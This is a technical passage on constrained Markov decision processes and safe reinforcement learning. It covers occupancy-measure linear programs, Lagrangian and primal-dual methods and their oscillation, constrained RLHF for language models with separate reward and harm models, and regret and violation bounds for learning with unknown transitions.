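The lower limit is an ordinary threshold on a reward of 1 for each step in B, and the upper limit is an ordinary threshold on the same quantity treated as a cost. The earlier limit of 6% on the share of steps in which the disk drive starts up is a constraint of this kind. In a product with an automaton, the sum includes every copy of each state in B.

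Suppose the robot with site and base may spend at most 30% of its long-run time at base. If it goes with probability g, the share of time at base is 0.2g + (1 − g) = 1 − 0.8g, so g must be at least 0.875. Each run still spends either all or none of its long-run time at base. To limit the share on individual runs, the designer needs per-run thresholds and therefore the combined program.

Jan Křetínský showed in 2021 that a single linear program can maximise a long-run average reward while requiring that an LTL formula hold with a minimum probability and that steady-state limits be met. He reduces all the requirements to several long-run averages. MultiGain 2.0, which Severin Bals and colleagues presented in 2023, implements this method. It extends the earlier tool MultiGain and handles several long-run average rewards, LTL formulas and steady-state limits together. It also draws trade-off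 curves for two or three rewards, and it can change the linear program to exclude solutions that need unbounded memory. In the two-room example, requiring a small minimum share of time in A would exclude such solutions.

### States that must never be entered

Some states are so dangerous that no run may ever enter them. For this requirement, one changes the model before building the linear program:

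1. Mark the dangerous states as bad.
2. Remove every action that leads to a bad state with positive probability, however small.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left as bad, and repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

When formulas must hold with probability 1, Etessami and colleagues use the same two rules for removing actions and marking states, but start with the states from which no run can still reach the target states. Each round removes at least one action or marks at least one state, so the procedure soon ends.

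Suppose a robot can take a long road to a depot, where it earns 0.9 per step forever, or walk to a bridge. The only action at the bridge is to cross, which leads with probability 0.99 to a site where the robot earns 1 per step and with probability 0.01 into the river, where it stays and earns nothing. The procedure first removes the crossing. The bridge then has no actions left and becomes bad, so the procedure also removes the action of walking to it, leaving only the long road.

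Removing these actions rules out no safe scheduler, because if a scheduler takes a removed action even once with positive probability, some possible run leads to a dangerous state. No scheduler for the remaining model can enter a dangerous state. If the initial state is bad, no safe scheduler exists. Otherwise the linear program for the remaining model gives the right answer for any thresholds, and all the earlier results apply. Removing the actions is also more reliable than adding a constraint that sets the probability of danger to zero, since a solver that works with rounded numbers might return a scheduler with a small risk of danger.

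The alternative is to subtract an expected penalty for danger from the reward. If each step in the river incurs a penalty of λ, going over the bridge yields an average of 0.99 − 0.01λ, which is more than 0.9 when λ is below 9. A penalty of 20 therefore keeps the robot off the bridge. But if the site gave a reward of 2 per step, the average would be 1.98 − 0.01λ, and the penalty would have to be at least 108. For any fixed penalty, a large enough reward makes the risk worthwhile.

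A limit on the expected cost does not depend on the size of the reward, but it allows some risk. If at most 0.5% of runs may end in the river, the robot can take the bridge with probability 1/2 and earn 0.945 on average, compared with 0.9 when it must stay off the bridge.

Even when the long-run limit is zero, a scheduler can meet it and still enter a dangerous state that no run should enter, if the run can leave that state again. Suppose someone pulls the robot out of the river after each fall. The long-run average is the fraction of time spent in the river, which is zero if the robot falls in once, or even infinitely often at ever longer intervals.

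But removing actions can be too strict. If the long road also had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in the river, the procedure would remove it too, and the robot would have no safe scheduler. A limit on the probability of danger would still distinguish between the two routes. The procedure also requires exact information about which transitions are impossible, which a program that is still learning the model does not have.

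## Constrained reinforcement learning: occupancy measures and Lagrange multipliers

An algorithm that learns by trial and error is not given the transition probabilities, so it cannot write down the linear program, but it can still use the linear program's structure. Safe reinforcement learning usually starts from a constrained MDP, where the learner maximises one expected reward subject to thresholds on others. Most researchers discount the rewards instead of taking long-run averages, which simplifies the mathematics but changes what a threshold guarantees.

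### The discounted program

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward at step t counts γ^(t−1) times as much as a reward at the first step. Multiplying these weights by 1 − γ makes them add up to 1, which puts discounted values on the same scale as long-run averages. The discounted occupancy measure d(s,a) is the share of the total weight that falls on action a in state s:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_{t≥1} γ^(t−1) · p_t(s,a),

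where p_t(s,a) is the probability that the scheduler takes a in s at step t. The discounted average of reward r_i is the sum of r_i(s,a) · d(s,a), so each threshold is again a linear inequality. The only other constraints are that d is non-negative and that, for every state s,

Σ_a d(s,a) = (1 − γ) · μ(s) + γ · Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') · d(s',a').

This program needs one variable per state-action pair, while the long-run program needs two. If each step is the last with probability 1 − γ, then d(s,a) is the probability that the last action is a, taken in s. The expected number of times the scheduler takes a in s before the last action is γ/(1 − γ) · d(s,a). So d replaces the recurrent flow x, and the transient flow y needs no variable of its own because it is a fixed multiple of d. If we substitute both into the transient equation and multiply by 1 − γ, we get the equation above.

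A memoryless scheduler is now always enough. Given a solution d, the scheduler chooses action a in state s with probability d(s,a) divided by the total of d over all actions in s. Its state totals satisfy the same equations as those of d. These equations have only one solution, because the difference between two solutions would be at most γ times as large as itself and so must be zero. The two sets of totals are therefore equal. This argument doesn't use end components, so it works for every chain structure.

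In the one-way example with γ = 0.9, the scheduler that tosses a coin at the start earns discounted averages of (0.5, 0.45). The second average is below 0.5 because the step that moves the run to state 2 earns nothing. A memoryless scheduler that moves with probability 1/11 at each step earns exactly the same averages. It stays in state 1 for ten steps on average, and at this discount factor those early steps carry about half the total weight.

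### Convex in the flow but not in the policy

The possible vectors d form a convex polytope, and every discounted average is linear in d. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) uses this structure to maximise any concave function of d, not only linear ones.

When the state is a camera image, however, there are too many states to give each one a variable. Practitioners instead train a parametrised policy, a memoryless scheduler that computes its action probabilities from adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. Optimising over these numbers is no longer a convex problem. In the one-way example, if the scheduler moves with probability p, the first discounted average is (1 − p)/(1 + 9p). This is 1 for p = 0 and 0 for p = 1, but only about 0.09 for p = 1/2. Averaging the occupancy measures for p = 0 and p = 1 instead gives p = 1/11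 and a value of 0.5.

The set of policies that meet a constraint need not be convex either. Suppose a robot reaches a hazard only if it opens two doors in a row. One policy always opens the first door and never the second, and another never opens the first but would always open the second. Neither reaches the hazard, but a policy halfway between them, which opens each door with probability 1/2, reaches it with probability 1/4. Gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, so in general they can get stuck at a local optimum.

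### Zero duality gap

Suppose the robot that chooses between going and holding should maximise its output while keeping its safety at 0.6 or more. We can use long-run averages because, under a memoryless scheduler, this robot's discounted averages are γ times its long-run averages.

As in the earlier discussion of strong duality, a price λ on safety turns this into a problem with a single reward. At site, being fast then earns 1 per step and being careful earns 0.5 + λ, so the two tie at λ = 0.5. Below that price the best scheduler is to go and be fast, which gives an output of 0.8 and a safety of 0.2. Above it, the best scheduler is to go and be careful, which gives 0.4 and 1. The highest value of output + λ · (safety − 0.6) is therefore

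D(λ) = max(0.8 − 0.4λ, 0.4 + 0.4λ).

The dual function has a minimum of 0.6, at λ = 0.5. The highest output the robot can reach while meeting the safety threshold is also 0.6, so the duality gap, the difference between these two values, is zero. The minimizing λ is also the rate at which the best output falls as the threshold rises, so raising the threshold by 0.01 lowers the best output by 0.005.

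For finite models, the zero duality gap follows from linear programming duality. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the same result for discounted problems with continuous states and actions. For any two sets of thresholds, a weighted average of the two best occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure, and it meets the weighted average of the thresholds. The best value of the main reward is therefore a concave function of the thresholds, which implies a zero gap if some scheduler exceeds all of them.

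That last requirement, Slater's condition, also keeps the optimal λ finite. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, show that if some scheduler exceeds the threshold by ξ and earns d less reward than the constrained optimum, the optimal λ is at most d/ξ. A robot that goes and is careful exceeds the safety threshold by 0.4 and produces 0.2 less output than the constrained optimum, so λ is at most 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, which is its exact value here.

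Suppose that for every scheduler, some parametrised policy has action probabilities that differ from the scheduler's by at most ε in total in each state. Paternain and colleagues prove that the optimal value of the dual problem for parametrised policies then falls short of the true optimum by at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ), where the constant depends on the size of the rewards and the multipliers. The factor 1/(1 − γ) rises from 10 at γ = 0.9 to 1,000 at γ = 0.999 because small errors at each step add up over a longer horizon.

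Paternain and colleagues tested this on a grid where the shortest path to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the learner must avoid with probability 99%. When they solved the single-reward problem exactly for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. With one gradient step per update, it shrank more slowly. When they merged grid cells, so that the policy had to be the same within each merged group, the gap grew, and with the coarsest grid the learner found no successful policy. They also note that most policies used in practice do not satisfy their assumption, because the network usually outputs only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

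A duality gap can also appear when the constraint must hold for every model in a range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with an uncertain transition probability, where the gap is positive but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. The worst model for one scheduler may not be the worst for another, so worst-case values are no longer linear in a single occupancy measure.

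### The multiplier method and why it oscillates

A learner does not know the right price in advance, so it adjusts λ as it goes. For the robot, each round has two steps:

1. Find the best scheduler for the single reward output + λ · safety.
2. Measure its safety and replace λ by max(0, λ − η · (safety − 0.6)), where η is a small step size.

The first step is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so existing algorithms can solve it. The second step raises the multiplier λ when safety is below 0.6 and lowers it when safety is above 0.6. This is gradient descent on D, because the slope of D at λ is the safety of the best scheduler for that λ minus 0.6.

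With η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the robot is fast for the first 13 rounds, and λ rises by 0.04 in each. This takes λ past 0.5 to 0.52, so the robot switches to being careful and λ falls back to 0.48. From then on, the robot alternates between a safety of 0.2, which breaks the constraint, and a safety of 1, which is far more than the constraint requires. A smaller step size brings λ closer to 0.5 but does not bring the safety any closer to 0.6. As in the earlier two-room example, even the exact value of λ does not single out a suitable scheduler.

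*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places, where an agent should spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much time as possible in the third. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability everywhere is optimal for this constrained problem. But for most values of the Lagrange multipliers, the scheduler that maximizes the Lagrangian either stays in one of the first two places forever or avoids waiting in either. When both multipliers are 1, every scheduler maximizes the Lagrangian, so the multipliers don't help to find one that solves the constrained problem.

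In practice, learners rarely solve the first step completely. Primal-dual methods alternate one gradient step on the policy with one on λ. They also oscillate, as *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows on a problem with one state and two actions.

### Averaging and regularising

Although the robot alternates, the average of its two schedulers is right, with output and safety both at 0.6. Ding and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for one such method, the average shortfall over T rounds in both the reward and the constraint shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. The rate doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

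Using this guarantee requires storing every policy and drawing one at random for each deployment. Lu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of memory and that the policy drawn may break the constraint badly. In the robot example, half of the robots would have a safety of 0.2. If the model is small enough to compute d, one can instead average the occupancy measures and read off a single scheduler, which chooses fast at site with probability 1/2. Averaging neural network weights does not have the same effect, because the policy is not linear in its weights.

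A second remedy is regularisation, which makes the best policy for each price unique. Entropy measures how random a choice is. If the learner earns a bonus of τ times the entropy of its action choice, the best robot at site is careful with probability

1/(1 + exp((0.5 − λ)/τ)).

This varies smoothly with λ instead of jumping from 0 to 1. For τ = 0.1, it is 0.73 at λ = 0.6 and 0.5 at λ = 0.5, where the safety is exactly 0.6. With η = 0.1, each round now shrinks a small error in λ by about a fifth, so the final policy is correct. But if τ is below 0.01, the curve is so steep that the same step size makes λ oscillate again. A large τ is also a problem, because in general the bonus pulls the policy away from the optimum.

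Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, proved that a method of this kind converges in its last iterate, meaning that the final policy itself is close to optimal. They also analysed an optimistic method, which uses a prediction of the next gradient at each step. They add that making the constraint slightly stricter during training can ensure that the final policy satisfies the original constraint. For the robot, training with a threshold of 0.65 would reduce output by 0.025.

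Lu and colleagues calculate that the regularised method from 2023 needs on the order of 1/ε^6 gradient evaluations for an error of ε. Its proof also assumes that a run can start in any state, which excludes the robot. Their own method needs about 1/ε^3.5 evaluations and doesn't make that assumption. Ignoring constants, the two bounds for an error of 0.01 are 10^12 and 10^7 evaluations. If their method updates the policy K times for every update of the multipliers, the exponent becomes 2 + 3/2^K, which approaches 2 as K grows.

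Many practitioners instead change how λ reacts. The ordinary update adds up past violations. In 2020 Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel added a term for the current violation and one for how fast it is changing, as in controllers for heating or cruise control. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy violates the constraint if λ reacts too slowly and becomes too cautious if λ reacts too strongly. The extra terms address this problem and reduce overshoot but, as *CSPO* (2026) notes, add more settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them, and it reports less oscillation in simulated environments.

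Such controllers would not help a robot that always switches to an exactly optimal deterministic scheduler, because its safety would still be either 0.2 or 1. Controllers work because neural networks change their behaviour gradually.

### Putting the multiplier or the violation into the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the switching part of the scheduler. During training, the policy learns the best action for every combination of state and λ. During use, λ keeps changing according to the usual rule, and each action depends on both the state and the current λ. The multiplier therefore serves as a memory of how far the run has fallen behind each threshold.

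They prove that, under their assumptions, the long-run averages along a run meet the thresholds with probability 1, while the expected main reward falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times the step size. In a test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

One assumption is that each stretch of the run earns, on average, what the current policy would earn from the initial distribution. This fails in multichain models. At site, the switching rule would make the robot careful in about 60% of its steps, because the rule tracks the safety of that one run. It therefore enforces the threshold on each run instead of in expectation, which lowers the expected output from 0.6 to 0.56, as in the earlier example with per-run thresholds.

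Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, store the accumulated violation z itself in the state. When a step changes it from z to z', the learner receives

r(s,a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z'),

where the penalty Φ is zero as long as z is not positive, then grows quadratically and finally linearly. When we add up these rewards over a run, all the penalties cancel except the one for the final violation. A changing multiplier would change the reward function and with it every value the learner has estimated. Here the reward function stays fixed on the enlarged state space, which leads to better learning guarantees for weakly communicating models.

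### Constrained policy optimisation

Another family of methods constrains each policy update directly. Achiam and colleagues introduced one such method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), in 2017. At each update, CPO estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the reward and the cost, then picks the change that most improves the estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost within its limit. These estimates are reliable only near the current policy, so CPO also limits how much the action probabilities may change.

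A policy can stay within the limit and still earn less reward than the limit allows. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every unconstrained optimum breaks the limit, every constrained optimum uses it up completely. If one left some of the limit unused, mixing in a little of an unconstrained optimum's occupancy measure would raise the reward while keeping the cost within the limit. The best robot therefore has a safety of exactly 0.6.

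The method splits each update into two parts. One part improves the reward in a direction that leaves the cost unchanged to first order, and the other moves the cost towards its limit from whichever side it is on. On a simulated navigation task, the method earned more reward than the comparison methods and kept the cost closer to the limit. The convergence proof assumes exact gradients and doesn't show that the final policy is globally optimal.

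A limit on expected cost is also a weak signal when violations are rare. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, therefore train a separate estimate of whether the current policy will lead to a violation later. If the update that improves task performance would raise this risk, they remove the conflicting parts of that update and of the update that lowers the risk, then combine the two. In an emergency-braking problem, their policy kept every tested state safe and came within 1.05% of the optimum on average. Their method is meant to keep the system from ever entering an unsafe state, which is a different requirement from a threshold on an average.

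Other methods use a multiplier that depends on the state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second network to output these multipliers and reports safe policies with high rewards on eight simulated tasks.

### A discounted limit is not a long-run limit

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a machine incurs no cost for ten steps, then a cost of 1 at every later step. Its discounted average cost is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, but its long-run average cost is 1. The machine would meet a discounted limit of 0.4 even though it incurs the maximum cost at every step after the tenth. With γ = 0.99, it would have to delay the cost for about 105 steps to get the same discounted average. If γ = 0.9 and the machine instead incurs a cost of 1 for the first ten steps and none afterwards, it would fail the limit with a discounted average of about 0.65, although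 its long-run average is 0.

For a fixed memoryless scheduler, the discounted averages approach the long-run ones as γ approaches 1. Choosing a γ close to 1 still doesn't solve the problem, because the best scheduler changes with γ. In the one-way example, the memoryless scheduler that matches the coin toss moves with probability 1/11 for γ = 0.9 and 1/101 for γ = 0.99. Its discounted averages approach (0.5, 0.5) as γ approaches 1, but its long-run averages are (0, 1) for every γ below 1. We therefore can't tell from the discounted program that the scheduler needs a second memory state.

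Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, argue that discounting favours policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. They adapted CPO to long-run averages, which required more than setting the discount factor γ to 1, because the bound behind CPO's updates contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. ACPO's bound instead depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. In tests with simulated robots, ACPO did better than CPO with a large discount factor. Its guarantee assumes that every state can reach every other under every policy, so it does not cover models where a run can settle into different sets of states.

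### Language models with separate reward and harm signals

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its score becomes the reward. A single score has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, collects separate comparisons for the two and trains a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. The language model should then

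maximise E[r(x,y)] subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ b,

where x is a prompt, y the response and b the limit. This is a constrained MDP with a single step, in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Training updates the language model and the multiplier λ together, with r − λc as the reward. A further penalty, with weight β, keeps the model close to the original one.

That penalty has the same effect as the entropy bonus. For a fixed λ, the best unrestricted policy gives each response a probability proportional to

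(its original probability) · exp((r(x,y) − λ · c(x,y))/β).

Suppose the original model gives detailed and cautious answers equally often. A detailed answer has a reward and a cost of 1, and a cautious answer has 0 for both. If β = 0.1 and the cost limit is 0.2, the correct multiplier λ is about 1.14, and the model then gives the detailed answer 20% of the time. The best policy is unique for every λ, so ties cannot cause oscillation. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses the formula to reduce its problem to a search for the best λ.

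A language model cannot represent every possible policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) also notes that the problem is no longer concave in the model's weights. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains a language model to write database queries under several constraints, proves that the duality gap depends mainly on how closely the model can approximate an arbitrary policy. But this approximation error is unknown for a real model, and a small gap does not ensure that training finds the best weights. The guarantees for averaged policies don't apply either, because developers deploy one final model.

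Even a perfect optimiser would only satisfy the constraint as the cost model measures it. If the cost model underestimates harm by 0.05 on average, the true average can exceed the limit by 0.05. The limit also applies to an average over prompts, so a model with a cost of 10 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest meets a limit of 0.1.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model is likely to meet its constraint, and adds a high-confidence version of that constraint. Among other successors, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty, and SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades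 off reward against cost while the model generates its response.

The learner also loses the infeasibility certificate. In the exact method, the multipliers grow without limit if no scheduler can meet the thresholds. In neural network training, a multiplier that keeps rising may mean that the thresholds cannot be met, or that training has not yet found a policy that meets them.

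## Learning to meet thresholds when the transition probabilities are unknown

In the simplified disk-drive model, a request arrives with probability 0.1 in each step that the drive is off. The linear program takes this number as an input, but a controller may have to estimate it by switching the drive off and counting requests. If 40 requests arrive in 400 such steps, the true value probably lies between 0.07 and 0.13. The controller must act while its estimate is still imprecise, and every step of learning uses power or makes someone wait.

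### Regret and violation

Suppose a learner should maximise the average of r_1 while keeping the average of r_2 at or above v. Let J* be the best average of r_1 that a scheduler with full knowledge of the model can earn within the threshold. After T steps, two sums measure how well the learner has done:

Regret(T) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} (J* − r_1(s_t,a_t)) and Violation(T) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} (v − r_2(s_t,a_t)).

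If both grow more slowly than T, the averages approach J* and v or better. Ignoring constants, a bound of √T allows an average error of 0.001 after a million steps, T^(2/3) allows 0.01, and T^(3/4) allows about 0.03. The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors, and most hold with high probability.

Neither regret nor violation is informative alone. Suppose the robot with two rooms and an ordinary door should stay in B as much as possible but spend at least half its time staying in A, so J* = 1/2. If it ignores the threshold and always stays in B, its regret is −1/2 per step, which looks excellent, but its violation is 1/2 per step.

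Violation(T) also lets later surplus cancel earlier shortfalls. A robot that spends 1,000 steps in B and then 1,000 in A has a violation of about zero. That is reasonable for an energy budget, where later savings make up for earlier waste, but not if something in room A breaks when left unattended for 1,000 steps. Yu, Bae and Lee point out that one earlier algorithm with "zero" violation guarantees only that the expected total is not positive, which does not ensure safety at every step.

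A stricter measure, positive violation, counts every shortfall and doesn't let surplus elsewhere offset it. Researchers mostly use it when learning proceeds in episodes that restart from the same initial distribution. They compare the expected cost of each episode's scheduler with the limit.

### Choosing a flow and a model together

The learner estimates P(s'|s,a) by the fraction of its visits to (s,a) that led to s'. It places an interval around each estimate, whose width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n visits to (s,a). The models whose transition probabilities all lie within these intervals form a confidence set, which contains the true model with high probability.

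An optimistic learner picks the flow and the model in the confidence set that together give the highest reward within the thresholds. If the request probability is p, keeping the drive's average power at or below 1 watt requires start-ups in at least a fraction p/(2(1 − p)) of the steps. This is 3.8% for p = 0.07, 5.6% for p = 0.1 and 7.5% for p = 0.13. The optimistic program therefore has a solution when start-ups are limited to 6% of the steps.

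Written with x(s,a) and P'(s'|s,a) as unknowns, the balance equations would contain products of unknowns. The program becomes linear if its variables are instead flows q(s,a,s') over a state, an action and the next state. Let q(s,a) be the sum of q(s,a,s') over s'. Balance then requires, for every state s,

Σ_{s',a'} q(s',a',s) = Σ_a q(s,a),

and an interval from l to u for the probability of moving to s' becomes

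l · q(s,a) ≤ q(s,a,s') ≤ u · q(s,a).

For the drive, the flow from off to start-up must be between 0.07 and 0.13 times the total flow at off. The learner computes its scheduler from q(s,a) as before, and the ratio q(s,a,s')/q(s,a) is the probability it has assumed for moving from s to s' under action a.

Optimism works because acting on a wrong estimate produces data that improves it. The true model is in the confidence set, so the optimistic value is at least J*. If the scheduler earns less than this optimistic value, it must be visiting state-action pairs whose estimated probabilities are wrong, and each visit narrows their intervals. The errors over n visits to one pair add up to about 1 + 1/√2 + ... + 1/√n, or roughly 2√n, which is where bounds of order √T come from.

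### Pessimism and the Slater condition

Optimistic learners can violate the thresholds while they learn. A pessimistic learner requires a scheduler to meet the thresholds under every model in the confidence set. With the interval from 0.07 to 0.13, start-ups might have to take up 7.5% of the steps, so no scheduler can guarantee a limit of 6%. A learner restricted to schedulers that meet this requirement would have none to run, so it would never collect the data it needs.

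To avoid violations from the first episode, the learner must already know a safe scheduler, and that scheduler must exceed the thresholds by some margin γ to leave room for experiments. The Slater condition guarantees that such a scheduler exists. Learners that allow some violation often need to know only γ, because the optimal Lagrange multiplier is at most 1/γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

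### Bounds for long-run averages

Four papers show the progress on long-run averages, starting with *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022). *Achieving Sub-Linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2023) moved to models with linear features, where d known numbers describe each state-action pair and the transition probabilities are linear in those numbers. The bounds then depend on d instead of the number of states. Yu, Baek and Lee improved the result for linear features in May 2026, and Yu, Bae and Lee returned to ordinary finite models in September.

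| Paper | Models | Regret | Violation | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ergodic | √T | constant | yes |
| Chen and colleagues | weakly communicating | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | yes |
| Chen and colleagues | weakly communicating | √T | √T | no known method |
| Ghosh and colleagues | weakly communicating, linear features | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | weakly communicating, linear features | √T | √T | no |
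| Yu, Baek and Lee | weakly communicating, linear features | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | yes |
| Yu, Bae and Lee | weakly communicating | √T | √T | yes |

In an ergodic model, every memoryless scheduler keeps returning to every state and does not get locked into a fixed cycle, so the learner explores no matter which one it follows. The total violation stays constant because the learner aims for a threshold that is stricter than the required one by an amount of order 1/√T. Over T steps, this builds up a surplus of order √T, which cancels the early violations. The guarantee therefore applies to the total violation after surplus is subtracted.

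The results for weakly communicating models compare the learner with an optimal memoryless scheduler whose averages do not depend on the starting state. Chen and colleagues cite a textbook theorem to argue that this scheduler exists, but the two-room robot is a counterexample, since memoryless schedulers can approach the optimum there but not reach it. Yu, Bae and Lee explicitly assume that such a scheduler exists.

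### Why long-run averages are harder to learn

The effect of a wrong transition probability depends on how much the possible next states differ in value. The bias b from the infeasibility certificates measures this, and its span is the difference between its largest and smallest values. The span was 20 in the certificate for the drive, so if the learner misjudges the request probability by 0.01, it misjudges the value of each step at off by 0.01 · 20 = 0.2.

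With a single reward, the span in the optimistic model cannot be much larger than the time it takes to travel between states, because an optimal scheduler in a bad state can always go to a good one. When the scheduler must also meet thresholds, it may not be allowed to make that trip, so the argument fails. Chen and colleagues write that two earlier papers appear to be wrong because they do not account for this difficulty.

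Their efficient algorithm avoids it by cutting the T steps into episodes of H steps. Before each episode, it solves an optimistic linear program for the next H steps from the current state. Values over H steps cannot differ by more than H, which limits the span. The program lets the transition probabilities differ between steps of the episode, although the real ones never change, because requiring them to be equal would make the problem non-convex. It also allows each episode some extra cost, since the episode may start in a bad state.

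When T steps are split into episodes of H steps, each of the T/H episodes loses a fixed amount because planning only looks as far as the end of the episode. Longer episodes reduce this total loss but magnify estimation errors, which add up to about √(HT). The two losses are equal when H is about T^(1/3), and both are then about T^(2/3). For a million steps, this means 10,000 episodes of 100 steps.

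These figures depend heavily on the number of states. For the drive with 165 states and three commands in each, a program for 100 steps has about 8 million variables. Chen and colleagues' formula for H reaches 100 only when T is about 80 billion.

The second algorithm uses episodes of about √T steps and adds constraints that keep the spans small. This gives √T bounds, but the constraints make the program non-convex. Both algorithms require as input the spans of the optimal scheduler's bias for the reward and for the cost.

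Yu, Baek and Lee replace the linear program with a Lagrange multiplier, relying on their strong duality theorem. They also limit the span directly by clipping, which lowers any estimated value that is too far above the smallest one. But the multiplier changes once per episode, and the resulting changes in the reward again add an error of about √(HT).

### Storing the violation in the state

Yu, Bae and Lee remove this error by storing the accumulated violation z in the state. Their algorithm runs for √T episodes of √T steps each.

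1. The learner starts with z = 0. After each step it adds v − r_2(s,a) to z and rounds to a multiple of 1/√T. The rewards are known, so the learner can predict this update exactly. It has to estimate only the original transition probabilities, and for these it can pool all visits to (s,a), whatever z was.
2. When a step changes z to z', the learner receives r_1(s,a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z'). The penalty Φ(z) is 0 for z ≤ 0, Λz²/(2W) for z between 0 and W, and Λ(z − W/2) above W, with W = √T and Λ = 2/γ.
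3. Before each episode, the learner works backwards from the last step to find the best action for every state, every z and every step. It adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n for an action it has taken n times in that state, so that rarely tried actions look attractive.
4. For each z, it clips the values so that no state is worth more than a fixed amount above the worst one.
5. It follows the resulting scheduler for one episode, then carries the current state and z into the next.

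The slope of Φ acts as a multiplier. With T = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, W is 100 and Λ is 20. At z = 50, one more unit of violation raises Φ by about 10, and above z = 100 it raises Φ by 20. With an ordinary quadratic penalty, the slope would keep rising with z, and the rewards could become too large for the proof.

The proof has three steps. First, the learner faces a problem with a single fixed reward, for which optimism and clipping give a regret of order √T. Second, the penalties cancel except for the last one, so this bound becomes

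Regret(T) + Φ(z) ≤ order √T,

where z is now the final violation. Since Φ is never negative, the bound on regret follows at once.

The third step has to rule out a large violation hidden behind a very negative regret. By strong duality, breaking the threshold cannot earn more than the optimal multiplier λ* per unit of violation, up to an error of order √T. The two-room robot that always stays in B gains 1/2 per step for a violation of 1/2, which matches its multiplier of 1. So Regret(T) is at least −λ*z minus a term of order √T, and the inequality above gives

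Φ(z) − λ*z ≤ order √T.

Above W, the penalty grows at rate 2/γ, which is at least twice λ*. The left-hand side therefore grows at rate at least 1/γ, so z is at most of order √T. No algorithm can improve on √T for both measures together by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, using about |S|²·|A|·T^(5/2) operations, but that is still about 8 · 10^19 for the drive with 165 states and a million steps. It also needs γ and the spans of the optimal scheduler's bias as inputs. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can reach √T with linear features.

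Yu, Bae and Lee compared the algorithms on a small chain of states, with ten runs of 32,000 steps. The regret and violation of their own algorithm both grew more slowly than T and stayed below those of Yu, Baek and Lee's algorithm. Violation grew in proportion to T for the efficient algorithms of Chen and colleagues and of Ghosh and colleagues, and the regret of Chen and colleagues' algorithm was negative. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because their constants can be too large for the bounds to be informative at 32,000 steps.

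### Staying within the limits in every episode

Two papers from October 2026 avoid positive violation altogether in problems with fixed-length episodes. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) allow the losses to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, while the transition probabilities and expected costs stay the same. The learner knows a baseline scheduler that keeps each expected cost at least d below its limit.

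At the start of each episode, the learner chooses at random between the baseline and a candidate found by optimism. Suppose the limit is 10, the baseline costs 8, and the learner knows only that the candidate costs at most 16. It then picks the baseline with probability

(16 − 10)/(16 − 8) = 3/4.

If the threshold is 10, the baseline policy costs 8, and the candidate policy's cost is initially known only to be at most 16, the learner can run the baseline in 3/4 of episodes and the candidate in the rest. The expected cost is then at most 3/4 · 8 + 1/4 · 16 = 10. As data accumulate, the upper bound on the candidate's cost falls and the learner can use the candidate more often. If the baseline costs 9.5 instead, it has to run in 92% of episodes at first, so learning is much slower.

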